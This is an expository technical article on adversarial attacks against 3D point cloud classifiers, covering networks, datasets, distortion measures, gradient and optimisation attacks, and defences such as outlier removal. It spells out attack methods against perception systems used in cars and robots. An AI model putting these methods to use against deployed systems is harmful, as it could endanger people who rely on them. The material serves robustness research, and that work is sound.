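# Dense adversarial attacks on 3D point clouds

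## Point clouds, classifiers and measures of distortion

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Depth cameras and lidar scanners (which measure distance with laser light) produce point clouds, and neural networks process them to help cars detect obstacles and robots recognise objects. An adversarial attack changes the input slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer, ideally without a person noticing the change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that such attacks can fool image classifiers, and *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) was among the first papers to show that they can also fool point cloud classifiers.

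A dense attack shifts nearly every point of the cloud by a small amount. For example, the altered cloud of a chair still looks like a chair, but the classifier labels it a vase. Nobody has a formula for whether a cloud still looks like the original object, so researchers use half a dozen approximate measures that give conflicting results.

A computer stores a cloud of $n$ points as a table with $n$ rows and three columns for the coordinates. The order of the rows doesn't matter because all $n!$ orderings describe the same object, so a classifier should return the same answer for each. Ordinary image networks cannot do this because they depend on a fixed grid of pixels.

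### How networks classify a point cloud

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, got round the ordering problem with a network of the form

$$f(\{p_1,\dots,p_n\}) = g\Big(\max_{i}\, h(p_i)\Big).$$

The function $h$ is a small network that turns the three coordinates of one point into 1,024 numbers, using the same weights for every point. The maximum is taken over all points, separately for each of the 1,024 numbers, and $g$ turns the resulting list into one score per class. The order of the points does not affect the maximum, so it does not affect the output. On the ModelNet40 benchmark, a plain network that read the points as an unsorted list classified 24.2% of objects correctly, compared with 83.8% for averaging over points and 87.1% for taking the maximum. Adding two networks that align the input and its features raised accuracy to 89.2%.

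For each of the 1,024 numbers, the maximum layer keeps only the largest value across all points. The points that supply at least one of these values are called critical points, and they matter to an attacker because they alone determine the output. Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud has at most as many critical points as the maximum layer has numbers. Since the cloud also has 1,024 points, this bound allows every point to be critical. In their figures, however, the critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object, and deleting half the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points.

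PointNet looks at each point alone and so misses local shape. DGCNN, short for dynamic graph CNN, connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours. In the version that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, adopted, output number $m$ for point $i$ is

$$x'_{im} = \max_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_m\cdot(x_j - x_i) + b_m\cdot x_i\big),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $a_m$ and $b_m$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term captures the shape around the point and the second its position. After each layer the network redraws the graph, now linking points with similar features, so that the legs of a table can become neighbours although they stand far apart. The network reaches 92.9% on ModelNet40. PointNet is the special case without neighbours. An attacker who moves one point in DGCNN's input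 also changes the features of the points connected to it, and possibly the graph itself.

Point transformers replace the maximum over neighbours with a learned weighted sum, known as attention. The layer of Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Point Transformer*, computes

$$y_i = \sum_{j\in N(i)} \rho\big(\gamma(\varphi(x_i)-\psi(x_j)+\delta_{ij})\big)\odot\big(\alpha(x_j)+\delta_{ij}\big), \qquad \delta_{ij}=\theta(p_i-p_j).$$

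The functions $\varphi$, $\psi$ and $\alpha$ are learned transformations of a single point's features, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are small networks, $\rho$ normalises the weights, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. A neighbour's influence depends on how its features differ from the point's own and on where it lies. The sum runs over 16 neighbours. Between layers, the network reduces the number of points by a factor of four. It does this four times, so 1,024 points become 4, and it averages their features before classifying. Accuracy on ModelNet40 is 93.7%. *PCT* (2020) describes another design, also called point transformer, in which every point attends to the whole cloud.

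*Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses PointNet, DGCNN, Zhao and colleagues' transformer and the newer Mamba3D as victim models. Older attack papers often use PointNet++ instead of the transformer and Mamba3D. PointNet++ applies PointNet to small regions and then to groups of regions.

### The two datasets

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly over each object's surface and scale the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. A displacement of 0.02 is then 1% of the sphere's diameter.

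These objects are clean and complete, unlike real scans. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) therefore built ScanObjectNN, introduced in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, from 2,902 objects in scanned indoor scenes, sorted into 15 categories. The scans have holes, noise and uneven density. The easiest variant contains only the object. The hardest, PB_T50_RS, shifts the box that crops each object from its scene by up to half the box's size, and also rotates and rescales it, so parts of the object are lost and parts of the background are included. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) reports 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds for this variant.

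PointNet's accuracy falls from 79.2% on the easiest variant to 68.2% on the hardest, and DGCNN's from 86.2% to 78.1%. Networks trained on ModelNet40 do far worse on the scans. Uy and colleagues tested six, and none reached 50% accuracy, even on the 11 categories that the datasets share.

PointNet misclassifies nearly a third of the hardest scans with no attacker present. Attack success rates leave these errors out because they count only objects that the classifier gets right before the attack. The samples can also be small. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) followed Xiang and colleagues in attacking 250 ModelNet40 objects, 25 from each of ten categories.

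### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write the attacked cloud as $P' = P + \Delta$, where row $i$ of $\Delta$ is the shift of point $i$. The attacker wants a wrong label and a small shift. One way to ask for both is to add them up:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{mis}(P+\Delta) + \beta\, D(P, P+\Delta).$$

$L_{mis}$ is the misclassification loss, which falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, $D$ measures distortion, and $\beta$ sets the price of distortion. The other way fixes a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ in advance:

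$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{mis}(P+\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(P, P+\Delta) \le \epsilon.$$

Wen and colleagues call the penalty and budget forms equivalent. The attacker's goal is the same in both, but they lead to different experiments. The penalty form requires a search for $\beta$. Wen and colleagues start at 2,500 and adjust it by binary search over ten rounds of 500 gradient steps each. The search nearly always ends in a misclassification, so attacks differ mainly in the distortion they needed. A budget caps the distortion from the start, and the experiment measures the success rate. A 100% success rate under a penalty is therefore not directly comparable with an 80% rate under a tight budget. To make dense attacks comparable, Tang and colleagues tune each one to its highest success rate and then compare distortions.

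The loss depends on whether the attack is untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker can minimise the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, so the attacker minimises $-\log$ of that label's probability. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on ModelNet40 can succeed with any of 39. Xiang and colleagues therefore studied only the targeted case.

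Both minimisations need gradients, and therefore access to the network's weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. An attacker can also compute the adversarial cloud on one network and submit it to another whose gradients the attacker can't access. The attack transfers if the second network also misclassifies the cloud. White-box success is weak evidence that an attack will transfer, since a shift can exploit a quirk of one set of weights.

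"Dense" mostly describes an attack's result, since both formulas allow every point to move but don't require it. When Tang and colleagues ran five dense attacks on ModelNet40, all 1,024 points moved against DGCNN, the point transformer and Mamba3D. Against PointNet, between 670 and 1,003 points moved, probably because a point receives no gradient if it doesn't supply the maximum for any feature in PointNet's max pooling. A sparse attack adds a constraint that limits the change to a small subset of points, often a few dozen. Some dense attacks restrict $\Delta$ in other ways, by limiting its direction or by using the graph Fourier transform to write it as a sum of smooth and rough patterns, but they keep the same overall objective.

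### Distances between two clouds

Everything now depends on $D$. If each attacked point has a known original, the simplest choice is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared shifts:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|p'_i - p_i\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest single change, and the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts the points moved, also appear as budgets or counts. Like the $\ell_2$ norm, both compare row $i$ of one cloud with row $i$ of the other, even though point clouds have no order. Swapping two distinct points leaves the set unchanged, but the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is nonzero.

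Chamfer distance avoids this by comparing each point with whatever lies nearest in the other cloud:

$$D_C = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{p'\in P'}\|p-p'\|_2^2.$$

Hausdorff distance keeps only the worst case:

$$D_H = \max_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|_2^2.$$

Earth mover's distance looks for the cheapest one-to-one matching $\phi$ between the clouds, as if each point were a pile of earth to carry to a new place:

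$$D_{EMD} = \min_{\phi:P\to P'}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in P}\|p-\phi(p)\|_2.$$

Other papers use the same names for different formulas. *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction* (Fan, Su and Guibas, 2016) sums the Chamfer terms instead of averaging them, which multiplies the value by 1,024 for a cloud of 1,024 points. It also does not divide the earth mover's distance by $n$. *Pix3D* (2018) averages the Chamfer terms but does not square them. Xiang and colleagues use only the half of the Chamfer distance measured from adversarial to original points, because they designed this version for attacks that add points and leave the originals unchanged.

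Hausdorff distance needs the most care because its definition varies between papers. The textbook form is unsquared, but Xiang et al. and Wen et al. square it, so a point 0.1 off the surface gives 0.1 under the first definition and 0.01 under the second. The direction also varies. Naderi and Bajić describe the distance as measured from each adversarial point, but their formula measures it from each original point.

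Tang and colleagues cite a source for the Hausdorff distance but give no formula. Judging from their results, the distance they report is almost certainly squared. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, their sparse attack moves 34 points on average, with a Chamfer distance of $0.741\times10^{-4}$ and a Hausdorff distance of 0.00315. Only the moved points can contribute to the Chamfer sums, so their squared gaps must average about 0.0011 or more, and the largest must be at least that big. A squared Hausdorff distance of 0.00315 is consistent with this, whereas an unsquared one would make the largest squared gap about 0.00001, a hundred times too small.

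### Normals, curvature and roughness

None of these distances takes notice of whether the surface stays smooth. Measures that do need the normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface, which a bare list of coordinates does not contain. Wen and colleagues estimate it from the 16 nearest neighbours of a point $p$. They form the $3\times3$ covariance matrix

$$C = \sum_{q\in N_p}(q-p)(q-p)^{\top}$$

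and take the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The reason this works is short. For any unit vector $u$, the product $u^{\top}Cu$ equals $\sum_q\big((q-p)\cdot u\big)^2$, the sum of squared distances from the neighbours to the plane through $p$ perpendicular to $u$. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue makes that sum as small as possible, so its plane fits the neighbours best. The plane is the estimated tangent plane, and the vector is the normal $n_p$. The method cannot tell inside from outside, since $-n_p$ fits equally well.

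With a normal in hand, local curvature is the average tilt of the directions from a point to its neighbours:

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N_p}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|.$$

On a flat patch every direction is at right angles to the normal and $\kappa$ is 0. At the tip of a needle it approaches 1. The curvature change between two clouds is the mean squared difference

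$$D_{curv} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'}\big(\kappa'(p')-\kappa(p)\big)^2,$$

where $p$ is the original point nearest to $p'$. For $\kappa'$, Wen and colleagues reuse the normal at $p$ instead of estimating a new one, because they can compute the original normals in advance.

Geometric regularity, which they introduced as an evaluation score, is the average distance of a point's neighbours from its tangent plane $T_p$, taken at the worst point of the cloud:

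$$R(P') = \max_{p\in P'}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in N_p}\|q-\mathrm{proj}_{T_p}\,q\|_2.$$

A lower score means a smoother cloud. The formula does not use the original cloud, and a clean table with sharp edges already scores above zero, so a value of 0.15 after an attack means little without the value before it.

### A spike and an inflated sphere

If 1,024 points are sampled at random from a sphere of radius 1, a point's nearest neighbour is on average about 0.055 away. One way to distort this point cloud is to pull a single point straight out by 0.3. Another is to move every point outwards by 0.02.

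The single point leaves a plainly visible spike. Its squared distance to the original cloud is 0.09, which adds $0.09/1024 \approx 0.88\times10^{-4}$ to the Chamfer distance. In the other direction, the spot it left has another point about 0.055 away, which adds roughly $0.03\times10^{-4}$. The total is close to $0.9\times10^{-4}$. In the inflated sphere, every point is 0.02 from its nearest counterpart in both directions, so the Chamfer distance is $2\times0.0004 = 8\times10^{-4}$, nine times that of the spike. The squared Hausdorff distances are 0.09 and 0.0004, which puts the spike 225 times higher. The remaining measures follow from the same geometry, with 16 neighbours per point:

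| Measure | One point out by 0.3 | Every point out by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Chamfer distance | about $0.9\times10^{-4}$ | $8\times10^{-4}$ |
| Earth mover's distance, per point | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Hausdorff distance, squared | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| Hausdorff distance, not squared | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Curvature change | about $6\times10^{-4}$ | 0 |
| Geometric regularity | about 0.1 | about 0.03, 2% above the clean sphere |

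The spike is the smaller change by the $\ell_2$ norm, Chamfer distance and earth mover's distance, but few people looking at the two clouds would call it smaller. Wen and colleagues argue that viewers judge a bare point cloud mainly by depth and outline, since it has no texture or shading to mask changes, and a stray point disturbs both. The inflated sphere is still a sphere, only 2% larger, and scaling it back to radius 1 would undo the attack.

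Chamfer distance is designed to be insensitive to a few stray points. Fan and colleagues introduced it to train networks that reconstruct shapes from photographs, and they rejected Hausdorff distance because it is too sensitive to such outliers. This design is sensible for reconstruction, but it means that an attacker who minimises Chamfer distance is penalised only lightly for outliers. Statistical outlier removal, a defence that deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, is good at removing them.

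Hausdorff distance has the opposite weakness, since it gives the same score whether one point moves by 0.02 or all 1,024 do. The direction of the formula matters here too. The spike's squared distance drops from 0.09 to about 0.003 when the formula starts from the original points, as in the version that Naderi and Bajić print, because only one original point is missing from the new cloud and another point lies close to where it was.

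Even the roughness score is unreliable at the spike. The tip's 16 neighbours lie 0.3 below it but spread only about 0.25 to each side, so the covariance method estimates a normal that points sideways, along the surface. The score still rises, but partly by luck. The curvature term avoids this problem because it uses the normal from the original cloud.

The ranking of real attacks also depends on the distance measure. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, Tang and colleagues measured a Chamfer distance of $2.855\times10^{-4}$ for SI-Adv, a dense attack that restricts the direction of movement, and $4.869\times10^{-4}$ for GeoA³, the attack of Wen and colleagues. But SI-Adv's Hausdorff distance was more than four times that of GeoA³, 0.0226 against 0.0052. Neither distance establishes which attack a person would find harder to notice. In a comparison of reconstructed shapes, *Pix3D* reports a correlation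 of only 0.49 between Chamfer distance and human judgement.

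## The first gradient and optimisation attacks, 2018–2019

The first dense attacks on point clouds adapted older attacks on images. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had used optimisation to search for a small change to an image that would fool a classifier, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had found that one step along the gradient can be enough. Xiang and colleagues adapted the optimisation method to point clouds in 2018, and Liu, Yu and Su (2019) adapted the gradient method in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. Researchers still use both. For example, *APC* (2026) tests a new defence against eleven attacks, including Xiang and colleagues' method (under the name Perturb) and the gradient attacks IFGM and PGD.

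### The optimisation attack

Xiang and colleagues use the penalty form of the attack, with a misclassification loss taken from Carlini and Wagner:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\Big(\max_{c\neq t} Z_c(P+\Delta) - Z_t(P+\Delta)\Big)^{+} + \beta\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

$Z_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, before conversion to a probability, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The operator $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the margin by which the highest-scoring other class exceeds the target. If a cloud scores 9 as a chair and 4 as a vase, and the target is "vase", this term is 5. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal.

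From then on only the penalty has a gradient, so the optimiser shrinks the shift until the chair score exceeds the target score again. The finished cloud therefore lies barely past the boundary between the two classes. Naderi and Bajić give a more general version in which the loss keeps falling to $-\kappa$, so the target score must lead by $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the misclassification more secure but requires a larger shift.

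No single value of the weight $\beta$ suits every object, so each attack searches for its own. If $\beta$ is too small, the attack succeeds but shifts the points more visibly than necessary, and if it is too large, the points move too little to change the label. Binary search raises $\beta$ after a success and lowers it after a failure, halving the remaining interval each time. Xiang and colleagues run ten rounds per attack and keep the successful cloud with the smallest shift. Tang and colleagues still used this procedure in 2025.

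The attack succeeded in all 2,250 trials on PointNet, which targeted each of the nine other classes for each of 250 test objects. The $\ell_2$ norm of the shift averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.09 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.47 for the hardest. A shift of norm 0.30 spread evenly over 1,024 points would move each by less than 0.01, but about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by no more than 0.03. The first dense attack thus already concentrated most of the shift in about 200 points, although its objective doesn't limit how many points move.

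The adversarial clouds rarely fooled other networks. When any wrong label counted as a success, 3.9% of them fooled PointNet++ and 1.9% fooled DGCNN. Even a second PointNet, trained from different initial weights, misclassified only 5.5%. Xiang and colleagues suspected that a special property of 3D networks was responsible. The loss probably contributes too, since a cloud that barely crosses one network's decision boundary can easily fail to cross another's.

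Xiang and colleagues also added new points to the clouds, and the result depended on the distance penalty. With a Hausdorff penalty, the attack added 88 points on average, none more than 0.18 from the object. With a Chamfer penalty, it added only 51, but some were as far as 0.42 away. Both versions always succeeded. As in the spike example, Chamfer distance penalises a few distant points only lightly, so the optimisation could place some far from the object. GeoA³ later kept Xiang and colleagues' optimisation scheme for shifting points but replaced the $\ell_2$ penalty with geometric ones.

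### One step, many steps and a budget

Gradient attacks skip the search for $\beta$ and fix the size of the shift in advance. Let $J$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability of the true class. An untargeted attacker wants it to rise. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $J$ with respect to point $i$, a small shift changes the loss by roughly

$$J(P+\Delta)-J(P)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\cdot\Delta_i .$$

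The fast gradient method treats this approximation as exact and takes the best step that the budget allows. When no coordinate may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best step adds $\epsilon$ wherever the derivative is positive and subtracts it wherever the derivative is negative:

$$\Delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P J).$$

For a targeted attack, $J$ uses the target label and the attacker subtracts the step instead.

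One step can be weak because the approximation holds only near the original cloud. The iterative fast gradient method, or IFGM, takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

$$P_{s+1}=P_s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{P_s} J),\qquad P_0=P.$$

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a random start and a projection. The attacker first shifts the points at random within the budget. Each gradient step then follows, and whenever the total shift exceeds the budget, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest allowed shift:

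$$\Delta_{s+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(\Delta_s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P J(P+\Delta_s))\big).$$

If the budget limits each coordinate, projection clips every entry of $\Delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. If it limits the $\ell_2$ norm of $\Delta$ over the whole cloud, projection multiplies $\Delta$ by $\epsilon/\|\Delta\|_2$ whenever the norm exceeds $\epsilon$. The random start helps the attacker when the gradient at the original cloud is unhelpful. Many versions of IFGM, including the one Naderi and Bajić give, also clip shifts to a budget, so they differ from PGD mainly in lacking the random start.

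Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, compared the methods on a PointNet that they had trained on attacked clouds to make it more robust. It classified 80.5% of clean clouds correctly. When each coordinate could change by at most 0.05, accuracy was 72.8% after a single step, 24.3% after 200 iterated steps and 16.1% after 200 steps of PGD. An ordinary PointNet's accuracy under PGD was 7.1% with a limit of only 0.01, which lets a point move by at most 0.017, and zero with a limit of 0.075.

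The attack in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) needed larger shifts. It limited the average unsquared distance from the attacked points to the original cloud. PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 59.2% at an average distance of 0.02, to 9.3% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.06. The two experiments used different PointNets, but the comparison suggests that many small steps under a tight limit per coordinate use the allowed distortion more efficiently.

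Papers use the names IFGM and PGD for attacks with different settings. Liu and colleagues used ten iterations, whereas *3D-ANC* (2025) uses 100 iterations with a step of 0.02 and a limit of 0.5. The effect of such a limit depends on the norm. A limit of 0.5 on the $\ell_2$ norm over all 1,024 points allows a root-mean-square shift of only 0.016 per point, while the same limit on each coordinate lets a point move a quarter of the sphere's diameter along each axis. Reported success rates for the iterated attack vary accordingly: 90.1% in Liu and colleagues' tests on PointNet, 94.37% in *Self-Robust 3D Point Recognition via Gather-Vector Guidance* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), and about 99% in *Topo-ADV* (2026).

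*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits PGD to Liu and colleagues and describes it as projecting each point onto the surface triangle it came from. Liu and colleagues did propose an attack that uses this projection, but it is different from PGD and much weaker. PGD had the highest average success rate of the eleven attacks in the benchmark, so the benchmark code probably ran ordinary PGD.

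### Three ways to normalise the gradient

The sign function suits pixels, whose brightness can only go up or down, but a point can move in any direction. With all three derivatives nonzero, $\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ can only point towards one of the eight corners of a cube. Liu and colleagues therefore compared it with two alternatives. One normalises the gradient of each point separately, and the other normalises the gradient of the whole cloud at once:

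$$\Delta_i=\epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta_i=\epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2},\quad \|g\|_2=\Big(\sum_{j}\|g_j\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The sign rule is the best single step when the budget limits the change in each coordinate, the per-point rule when it limits the distance each point moves, and the whole-cloud rule when it limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the entire shift.

Whole-cloud normalisation creates outliers because it moves each point in proportion to its gradient. If 1,023 points have gradients of equal length and one point has a gradient 20 times as long, the norm of the whole gradient is $\sqrt{1023+400}\approx 37.7$ times the shorter length. With $\epsilon=1$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the point with the long gradient moves by $20/37.7\approx0.53$, about a quarter of the way across the object, while every other point moves by 0.027. Per-point normalisation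 with their setting of $\epsilon=0.05$ would move all 1,024 points by 0.05. In preliminary tests, the three rules had similar success rates when iterated, so the choice of rule mostly affects how the perturbed cloud looks.

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of making the whole-cloud attack less visible. The first caps each point's shift at the average distance between nearest neighbours in the clean cloud. The second projects every moved point back onto the triangle from which it was sampled, which requires the original mesh. If the triangle has unit normal $n$ and a corner $t_1$, the projected point is

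$$p_{proj}=p'-n\,\big[n\cdot(p'-t_1)\big],$$

and the attack pulls points that land outside the triangle back to its edge. The shape then stays exactly the same, and only the density of points on its surface changes.

They attacked PointNet and PointNet++ on ModelNet40 and on 16 of its classes, hand-picked to look clearly different because even people confuse some ModelNet40 classes, such as chairs and stools. The last two columns of the table give the attack success rate after outlier removal (the defence explained below) and the average $\ell_2$ norm of the shift.

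| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | PointNet, 16 classes, outliers removed | $\ell_2$ norm, PointNet, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole cloud | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 4.6% | 1.0 |
| Iterated, whole cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 16.2% | 0.6 |
| Iterated, capped shifts | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 10.9% | 0.4 |
| Iterated, projected onto the mesh | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0.2 |
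| One step, per point | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| Iterated, per point | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 19.7% | 0.7 |
| Saliency attack | 56.4% | 9.8% | 40.9% | 0.5% | 2.6 |

The iterated attacks succeeded more often than the single-step ones while moving the points less. PointNet++ resisted single-step attacks better than PointNet but was more vulnerable to iterated attacks, so its greater complexity gave no general protection. Removing the easily confused classes reduced an iterated attack's success rate against PointNet from 90.1% to 74.2%.

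Capping the shifts lowered the attack's success rate on ModelNet40 by 13 percentage points, and projecting onto the mesh lowered it by 64. With a larger $\epsilon$, the projected attack's success rate levelled off at only 30–40%. Still, the projected attack caused roughly a quarter of the objects to be misclassified while keeping every point on the surface, so PointNet and PointNet++ depend partly on how evenly the points cover an object.

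Targeted attacks needed a larger $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 5$, the iterated whole-cloud attack succeeded 79.6% of the time on the 16 classes, and the network's average confidence in the wrong label was 97% when the attack succeeded. Xiang and colleagues had a 100% success rate on ten classes, but they searched over $\beta$ for every object.

More iterations also made the attack more specific to the model it was made to fool. Of the single-step clouds that fooled PointNet on the 16 classes, 30.6% also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of the iterated ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, as earlier research had done for attacks on images.

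### The saliency attack

The saliency attack in the last row of the table moves only a few selected points. Liu and colleagues adapted it from an image attack that changes as few pixels as possible. For each coordinate of each point, the attacker computes the derivatives of the true class's score and of the sum of all other scores. If the two derivatives have opposite signs, moving the point along that coordinate can lower the true class's score while raising the sum of the others, and the coordinate's saliency is the product of the derivatives' absolute values. If the signs agree, the saliency is zero. The attacker adds up the saliency of each point's three coordinates, picks the point with the highest total, moves each of its coordinates by 0.5 in the useful direction, and repeats this ten times.

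A change of 0.5 in all three coordinates moves a point by 0.87, almost the radius of the object. Moving nine or ten points this far gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 2.6 to 2.7, which fits the measured 2.6. The attack therefore changed less than 1% of the points, but its $\ell_2$ norm was more than four times that of the iterated whole-cloud attack.

The attack fooled PointNet 56.4% of the time on ModelNet40, but PointNet++ only 9.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues think large shifts have little effect on PointNet++ because it groups points within small balls. A point moved by 0.87 leaves its old group, and it has few neighbours to influence if its new position is isolated.

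### Statistical outlier removal

Points that stand far from the rest are easy to find and delete. For each point, Liu and colleagues compute the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours,

$$d_i=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|p_i-\mathrm{NN}_j(p_i)\|_2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_j(p_i)$ is the $j$-th nearest neighbour. They delete the point if

$$d_i>\mathrm{mean}(d)+\alpha\,\mathrm{std}(d),$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the whole cloud. They set $k=10$ and $\alpha=1$. Sun and colleagues and Ji and colleagues use $k=2$ and $\alpha=1.1$.

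On the sphere of 1,024 points discussed earlier, the ten nearest neighbours of a point are about 0.14 away on average. The tip of the 0.3 spike is more than 0.3 from all of its neighbours, so the rule deletes it. Inflating the whole sphere by 2% causes no extra deletions, because every distance and the threshold also grow by 2%.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 16 classes, outlier removal cut the success rate of the iterated whole-cloud attack from 74.2% to 16.2%, but it also made PointNet misclassify 2.6% of the clean clouds it had previously got right. Deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients instead cut the attack's success rate to 19.9%, and training on single-step whole-cloud attacks cut it to 37.1%. That training only reduced the success rate of the iterated per-point attack from 64.5% to 59.1%.

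More surprisingly, outlier removal also worked against attacks that make few outliers. It reduced the success rate of the capped attack from 45.2% to 10.9%, and that of the per-point attack from 64.5% to 19.7%. The strict threshold of one standard deviation may partly explain this. If the distances followed a bell curve, it would delete about 16% of the points even in a clean cloud. The defence therefore thins the cloud as well as removing outliers, and PointNet loses little accuracy when points are missing.

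*DUP-Net* (2018) removes outliers, then uses a network to add new points to the thinned cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this defence on clouds from a Carlini–Wagner attack that had reduced PointNet's accuracy to zero. The network alone restored accuracy to 23.9%, and adding outlier removal raised it to 84.5%, close to the 86.3% for clean clouds.

Liu and colleagues concluded that point cloud classifiers are easier to defend than image classifiers. Their evidence supports this only for attackers who don't know about the defence, because the attacks in their tests were computed without accounting for the deletion rule. When Sun and colleagues included the rule in the optimisation, accuracy fell back to zero.

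### Why some points receive no gradient

All of these attacks depend on gradients, but points that supply none of PointNet's maxima have a gradient of zero. The chain rule shows why. Ignoring ties, and writing $f_m$ for feature $m$ of the object, the gradient of point $i$ is

$$g_i=\sum_{m\,:\,i\ \text{supplies the maximum}}\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_m}\,\frac{\partial h_m(p_i)}{\partial p_i},\qquad f_m=\max_j h_m(p_j).$$

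If the point supplies no maximum, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. PointNet's two alignment networks also contain max-pooling layers, so in the full network a point has a zero gradient only if it supplies no maximum in any max-pooling layer.

Such a point can also move some distance without changing the network's output. Qi and colleagues mapped the region in which it can do so for individual objects by passing points from all over a cube through the network and keeping those whose features never exceeded the existing maxima. An attacker could push a point out of this region, where it would set a new maximum for at least one feature, but the gradient does not indicate which direction to push it.

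Liu and colleagues' measurements can be used to estimate how many points the single-step per-point attack moves. The attack moves each point with a nonzero gradient by 0.05 and leaves the others in place, so if $m$ points move, the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation is $0.05\sqrt m$. The reported average norm of 1.2 gives $m\approx580$, a little over half of the cloud.

Further steps move more points, because moving a critical point can lower its feature value below that of another point, which then supplies the maximum and receives a gradient at the next step. Of the five dense attacks Tang and colleagues ran on PointNet, IFGM moved the fewest points (670) and PGD the most (1,003). PGD's random start probably explains much of this gap, because it shifts points even if they have no gradient. All points moved on DGCNN, where each point contributes to the features of many neighbours and so has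 many more ways to affect a maximum.

Liu and colleagues also use the zero gradients to explain why deleting points is such an effective defence. An attack on PointNet distorts the points that supply the maxima and leaves many others unmoved. Once the defence deletes the distorted points, the unmoved ones supply the maxima, and they still follow the shape of the original object.

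## Attacks that penalise changes in surface geometry, 2019–2020

A photograph's texture helps hide small changes to its pixels. Wen and colleagues argued that the first attacks on point clouds copied the methods of image attacks without this advantage, since a bare point cloud has no texture to hide a stray point. In perception experiments they cite, outlines mattered most for recognising a shape, and adding shading, texture and motion improved people's judgements only slightly. A spike changes the outline, where people are most likely to notice it.

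Spikes are also easy to delete with statistical outlier removal, so it seemed that an attack without them would be harder to see and to defend against. Three attacks from this period dealt with the problem in different ways, and one showed that an attack can get past outlier removal while still distorting the object heavily.

### A penalty on gaps between neighbours

Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, wanted to turn attacked clouds into solid objects and 3D-print them. Stray points are a nuisance for this purpose, because software that rebuilds a surface from points can rarely make use of them. Tsai and colleagues therefore added a penalty on points that lie far from their neighbours:

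$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{mis}(P') + \frac{5}{n}\sum_{p'\in P'}\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|_2^2 + \frac{3}{n}\sum_{p'\in P'} w_{p'}\,d_{p'},\qquad d_{p'}=\frac1k\sum_{q\in N_{p'}}\|p'-q\|_2^2 .$$

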